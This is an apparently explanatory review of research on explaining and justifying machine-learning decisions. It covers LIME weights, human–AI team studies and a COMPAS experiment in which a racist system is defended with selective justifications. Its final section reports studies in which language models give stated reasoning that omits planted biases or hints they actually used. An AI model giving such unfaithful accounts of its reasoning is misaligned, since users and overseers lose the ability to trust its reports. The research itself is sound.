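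Chen and colleagues included the stock study in their survey of experiments on human understanding, and their argument fits it well. "Price/earnings ratio" means more than "feature A", but perhaps not much more to someone who has never bought a share. The Wikipedia sentences in Biran and McKeown's texts could have helped, since they came from outside the model, but the experiment did not test them separately. Chen and colleagues suggested providing another kind of outside information, how often the model is right when it relies on a particular feature. A participant told that predictions based on momentum were usually wrong would have had good reason to reject one.

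Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) also studied stock market predictions, using a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They tested explanations modelled on different kinds of reasoning and took the AI's confidence into account. When the AI was confident and correct, two of the explanation styles significantly increased agreement with it. They concluded that designers should consider the AI's confidence when deciding whether to show an explanation. Biran and McKeown's generator produces one whatever the classifier's confidence.

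### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The stock experiment was too old to be included, and it would not have qualified anyway because all its participants had the classifier's prediction when they chose stocks.

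On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations and more into how to divide the work between people and AI.

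The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design, with AIs that were 73% accurate, on three tasks: identifying birds, classifying satellite images and detecting fake hotel reviews. People who were 81% accurate at identifying birds reached 90% with the AI's help. People were 55% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews and reached 69% with the AI's help, which was still less than the AI's 73% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues proposed that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, doctors may be a better audience for justifications than the inexperienced investors Biran and McKeown tested them on.

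Explanations may still help in some cases. The results varied widely between experiments, and an average of no effect could include some kinds of explanation that help and others that do harm. The comparison was also mostly between different experiments, which differed in many other ways. The experiments also predate the language models now in common use, whose explanations are more fluent than a list of highlighted words or Biran and McKeown's templates.

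*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* later reanalyzed the 74 papers behind these results, comparing experiments in which participants learned whether their answers had been correct with experiments in which they did not. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people received both explanations and this feedback, but tended to do worse when they received explanations without it. This may be because feedback lets people learn which explanations go with correct predictions. The evidence is tentative, because few researchers have varied the feedback within a single experiment. Bansal and colleagues also gave feedback after every answer and still found no advantage of explanations over confidence. Biran and McKeown mention no such feedback in the stock experiment. If they gave none, their participants could not have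 discovered that the classifier was usually wrong.

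## Whether a justification must show how the model decided

Biran thought that only an explanation, not a justification, could make a system transparent or let users point out its errors. *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017) surveyed research under both terms. Other researchers have since distinguished the two differently, and they disagree about whether a justification that reveals nothing about the model is worth having.

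Part of the disagreement arises because a stated reason can be right in one of three ways and wrong in the other two. For example, someone might say that a bank's classifier predicted repayment because the applicant has large savings. This statement is what researchers call faithful if the savings raised the classifier's score. It is accurate about the world if people with savings repay more often. It gives a good reason to lend if it is fair to favour people who have savings.

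A correct account of how a model reached its prediction may be a wrong account of what causes the outcome, though the two accounts tend to converge as the model improves. Biran knew of only one work that explicitly acknowledged this difference, by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko.

### Real weights and borrowed ones

For a linear classifier, Biran and McKeown's justification also partly explains how the model decided. The effects add up to the classifier's score, so a sentence saying that savings counted in favour describes part of the calculation. Biran described the narrative roles as "rooted in the true details of the prediction". The text leaves out the weights and the size of each contribution, but readers can still use it to catch some errors. For example, someone at the bank can object if it lists an applicant's postcode as strong evidence. Biran therefore undersells his own method by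 treating the ability to find faults as a benefit of explanations alone.

This advantage shrinks when the weights come from LIME's approximation of a complex model. Suppose that part of a lender's score depends on how many credit accounts, *n*, an applicant already has (the formula is invented):

$$s(n) = 4n - n^2$$

A few accounts suggest experience with borrowing, and many suggest trouble. The model gives 3 points to an applicant with one account and 3 to an applicant with three. If *n* is the number of accounts, the straight line that approximates the model's curve is 1 + 2*n* near one account and 9 − 2*n* near three. Biran and McKeown's formula, weight times value, gives an effect of +2 for the first applicant and −6 for the second. The first would read that their accounts count in their favour and the second that theirs count against them, although the model gave both 3 points.

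Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make the same point with geometry, noting that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. They conclude that LIME, and a related method called SHAP that divides a prediction among its features, only rationalise what a complex model has done. That is a little harsh, because the lines in the example correctly show that one more account would help the first applicant and hurt the second. Such lines are useful for advice about small changes but unreliable for showing what counted for or against someone, which is how Biran and McKeown's sentences would present them.

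### What people want from an explanation

If users need reasons more than an account of how the model works, researchers need to know which reasons users find useful. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) complained that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. They looked at the reading list for the workshop where Biran and Cotton presented their survey. Of the 17 papers about explainable AI, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research. Four evaluated their methods with data on human behaviour.

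Miller and colleagues thought psychology and philosophy had already answered many of the field's questions. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. "Because he was hot" does not explain why Mr Jones opened the window if the listener expected him to turn on the air conditioning. People also pick out one or two causes from many, and tend to prefer abnormal ones.

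Biran and McKeown's "exceptional evidence" fits people's preference for explanations that cite something abnormal. Their default of mentioning every non-negligible feature fits that preference less well, and their formulas include no comparison with the answer the reader expected.

Miller and colleagues also report that people judge an explanation more by its usefulness and relevance than by how likely it is to be true, and that they prefer simple explanations even to more probable ones. Miller and colleagues offered these findings as a guide for designers, but a designer who followed them closely without also checking the text against the model could produce false explanations that people accept.

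### Justifying a decision instead of a prediction

Babic and colleagues want to give up on explaining complex models and instead justify the models' decisions. They rely on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which make the act right. A man who gives blood just to learn whether he has an infection has a motivating reason but not a good normative one, because he puts other patients at risk when he could have asked his doctor for a test.

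In Babic and colleagues' main example, an algorithm has put a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. To judge whether this is fair, Tom needs to know how his medical need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected survival compare with other people's, and that his race played no part. A list of LIME's weights would not tell him whether the decision was fair. Babic and colleagues think people can trust a model without understanding it if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable in this sense, much as people trust paracetamol although scientists still don't fully know how it works.

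Babic and colleagues' project differs from Biran and McKeown's, though both use the word "justification". A text that lists fever and a sore throat as evidence of influenza gives a doctor reasons to believe a prediction, but it doesn't address whether the hospital should treat this patient before another. Babic and colleagues also think that people, not machines, should do the moral reasoning, so their case for justification doesn't support using an automatic text generator.

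One good reason to look beyond a model's workings is that models often rely on proxies. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, and at the same score black patients were sicker than white ones. A perfect account of how the algorithm calculated costs would not have shown whether cost was the right thing to predict.

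The workings may still be relevant. Babic and colleagues compare their approach to an appeal court, where judges review the reasons a trial judge gave rather than what really moved her. They concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be an exception. Hidden discrimination seems to be a similar exception. They also imagine an organ-allocation algorithm that is fair and transparent except that it marks down people who drive red sports cars. They argue that understanding this algorithm would reduce people's trust in it. But it *should*, and a justification that listed only the medical criteria would have kept the rule hidden.

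Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, define explanation and justification by their purpose. An explanation describes how someone reached a decision, and succeeds if the recipient understands it. A justification gives reasons for thinking the decision legitimate, and succeeds if the recipient can accept them even when the outcome is bad for her. Either can appeal to technical standards, legal or social norms, personal values, or arguments that survive discussion between the two sides.

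They apply this to Parcoursup, the platform that has handled French university admissions since 2018. The ministry can point to a well-known matching algorithm and to the law that authorised it. Rejected applicants, about 23,000 of whom appeal each year, mostly don't dispute either. Many believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of her choice, and the standardised replies they receive don't address that belief. An accurate technical account and a sound legal one can therefore both fail as justifications, because neither deals with the applicants' actual objection.

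Tajouri and colleagues also recognise that a justification can succeed for bad reasons. A company might reject job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and say that it hires locally to support the community. That reason sounds responsible but may hide a wish to exclude poorer or minority applicants. Their definition even allows a justification to cite a norm that played no part in the system's design.

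### Defending a racist system

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how easily a dishonest organisation could do this. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS, a commercial program, had scored for risk of reoffending. They set aside 1,235 cases for testing and treated the rest as public records that anyone could use to check a claim.

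Their justifications all had the same form: people with this charge and this many past convictions are significantly more (or less) likely to reoffend than defendants in general. Each could use up to three facts from the criminal record, but not race, sex or age. A program searched every combination and kept those that passed a test of statistical significance. It didn't correct for the number of combinations tried, so some would pass by chance. Others would be true but selective, since the same person can belong to one group that reoffends more than average and another that reoffends less.

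Zhou and Joachims then tried to defend four decision systems. The first used the COMPAS predictions. The second was deliberately racist, sorting defendants into high and low risk by race. The third was an "oracle" that was always right about who would reoffend, and the fourth decided at random.

| Decision system | Decisions with a supporting justification | Agreement among similar cases | Agreement when justifications can mention race |
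|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91.6% | 67% | 69% |
| Racist | 88.3% | 62% | 92% |
| Oracle | 91.7% | 67% | 68% |
| Random | 83.5% | 50% | 50% |

The racist system could justify almost as many of its decisions as the one that was always right. For 850 of the 1,235 defendants (69%), the program found a justification for calling them high risk and another for calling them low risk. A defendant who saw only her own case could not tell which system had judged her.

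The middle column of percentages shows what auditors could learn by comparing cases. It measures how many of the people each justification could describe received the same decision. The racist system scored low, at 62%, but the honest systems scored only 67%, because a statement about two or three facts can never capture a whole decision. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold separating dishonesty from simplification.

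Letting auditors write their own justifications and include race did expose the racist system. Agreement rose from 62% to 92% for that system and hardly changed for the others. This test needs a record of the cases and decisions, but no explanation from the organisation that made the decisions.

The experiment has limits. Zhou and Joachims assumed, without asking anyone, that people would accept any simple, relevant and checkable justification. Their program also built its justifications from past outcomes without looking inside the decision system, whereas Biran and McKeown's generator starts from the classifier's weights. If a linear classifier relied heavily on race, Biran and McKeown's generator would normally produce a sentence about race.

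An organisation with something to hide could still get round this by choosing a selection strategy that drops the awkward feature, letting postcode stand in for race, or supplying Biran's software with invented effects. With a complex model, LIME's explanation may also be misleading. Zhou and Joachims cite earlier work on a racist model designed so that LIME would attribute its decisions to innocuous features. Readers couldn't detect any of this from the finished text, so its faithfulness protects them only if someone they trust can check how the organisation produced it.

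One defence of justification comes from Babic and colleagues, who accept that organisations can invent justifications but argue that having to state a reason gives others something to challenge. If a lender tells one applicant that a credit score of 690 is too low and accepts another with 670, the stated reasons conflict however the model made its decisions. This is right, but someone has to see both cases to notice the conflict. A defender can also say that explanations are no safer, because an organisation willing to invent a justification could invent an account of its model too. Zhou and Joachims would largely agree. They were criticising the legal "right to an explanation", and they recommend giving outside auditors the data.

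Finally, people must discover that a model sorts defendants by race before they can condemn it. This holds even if, as a defender might say, these were never justifications in the moral sense because nothing could justify such sorting. Babic and colleagues cite the study as an example of research on putting justification into practice, but do not discuss its negative result.

The experiment suggests that a justification does not have to show every reader how the model works, provided that somebody independent can examine the model or a large sample of its decisions. A few sentences about symptoms can be useful to Biran and McKeown's doctor, but a defendant facing an organisation that wants to defend itself needs more.

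### Turning scores into prose

Writing a justification can also introduce errors. When one program calculates feature scores from a model and another turns them into sentences, the sentences may misrepresent the scores, which may themselves misrepresent the model.

Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, tested the writing step by itself. They trained a neural network to make credit decisions, used LIME to score the features behind one refusal, and showed 39 people either a table of the scores or a text generated from the scores using templates. Readers of the text rated their understanding higher, at 4.35 out of 5 against 3.63, and were better at judging whether the decision had been close. But they were worse at identifying the factors that had favoured the applicant, answering 64% correctly against 90% for readers of the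 table.

According to the text, the applicant's overdrawn current account "produced 40% of the whole decision". It actually made up 40% of LIME's scores, which, as Forrest and colleagues note, describe a stand-in for the model. Readers couldn't tell this from the sentence. The refusal was also a mistake according to the original data, yet both groups said an explanation like the one they saw would make them trust the algorithm's decision more. With 39 people and a single decision, the study is too small to show how common such effects are.

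Templates copy the scores correctly, but Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei wanted more varied prose. In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, they trained language models to write it. They first had eight computer scientists describe charts of feature scores from 40 datasets and four scoring methods, including LIME and SHAP. Even these experts found the task hard. Only 469 of the 700 descriptions passed a manual check for accuracy and for covering what the researchers had asked for, and these became a dataset called TEXEN.

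Burton and colleagues used it to train two language models, BART and T5. They replaced the names of features with codes such as "F4" and put the real names back afterwards, so that the models had to learn to read the scores instead of guessing from familiar names. Reshuffling the codes gave them ten times as many training examples and reduced the error rate. They describe the texts as fluent and "largely accurate". When they instead trained the models to answer direct questions about the scores, T5 got 91% right.

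The codes kept general knowledge out of the text. One human description of a wine that a classifier labelled "high quality" lists volatile acidity among the main reasons, but doesn't say whether the wine had a lot or a little, although winemakers usually treat a high level as a fault. Biran and McKeown had used sentences from Wikipedia to supply this kind of background. The description also gives the classifier's confidence, 94.37%, as the likelihood that the label is correct, which is true only if the classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. The manual check compared each description with its chart, not with the model behind the chart.

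### When a language model gives its own reasons

Large language models can now write such descriptions without special training. They can also be asked to justify their own answers, in which case there may be no table of scores. The model writes its reasons the same way it writes any other text, and nothing in the method ensures that they reflect the calculation that produced the answer.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024), McKeown and her co-authors tested whether models' explanations of their own answers help people predict how the models will answer related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it then says that they can't, its explanation was a poor guide to how it answers. They found that the explanations often led to wrong expectations of this kind, and that the more plausible explanations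 didn't lead to more accurate predictions.

Other researchers have planted a cause for a model's answer and checked whether the model's stated reasons mention it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages may no longer hold. Biran and McKeown's templates produce stiffer prose, but with a linear classifier, anyone who has the weights can check every sentence about a feature's role.
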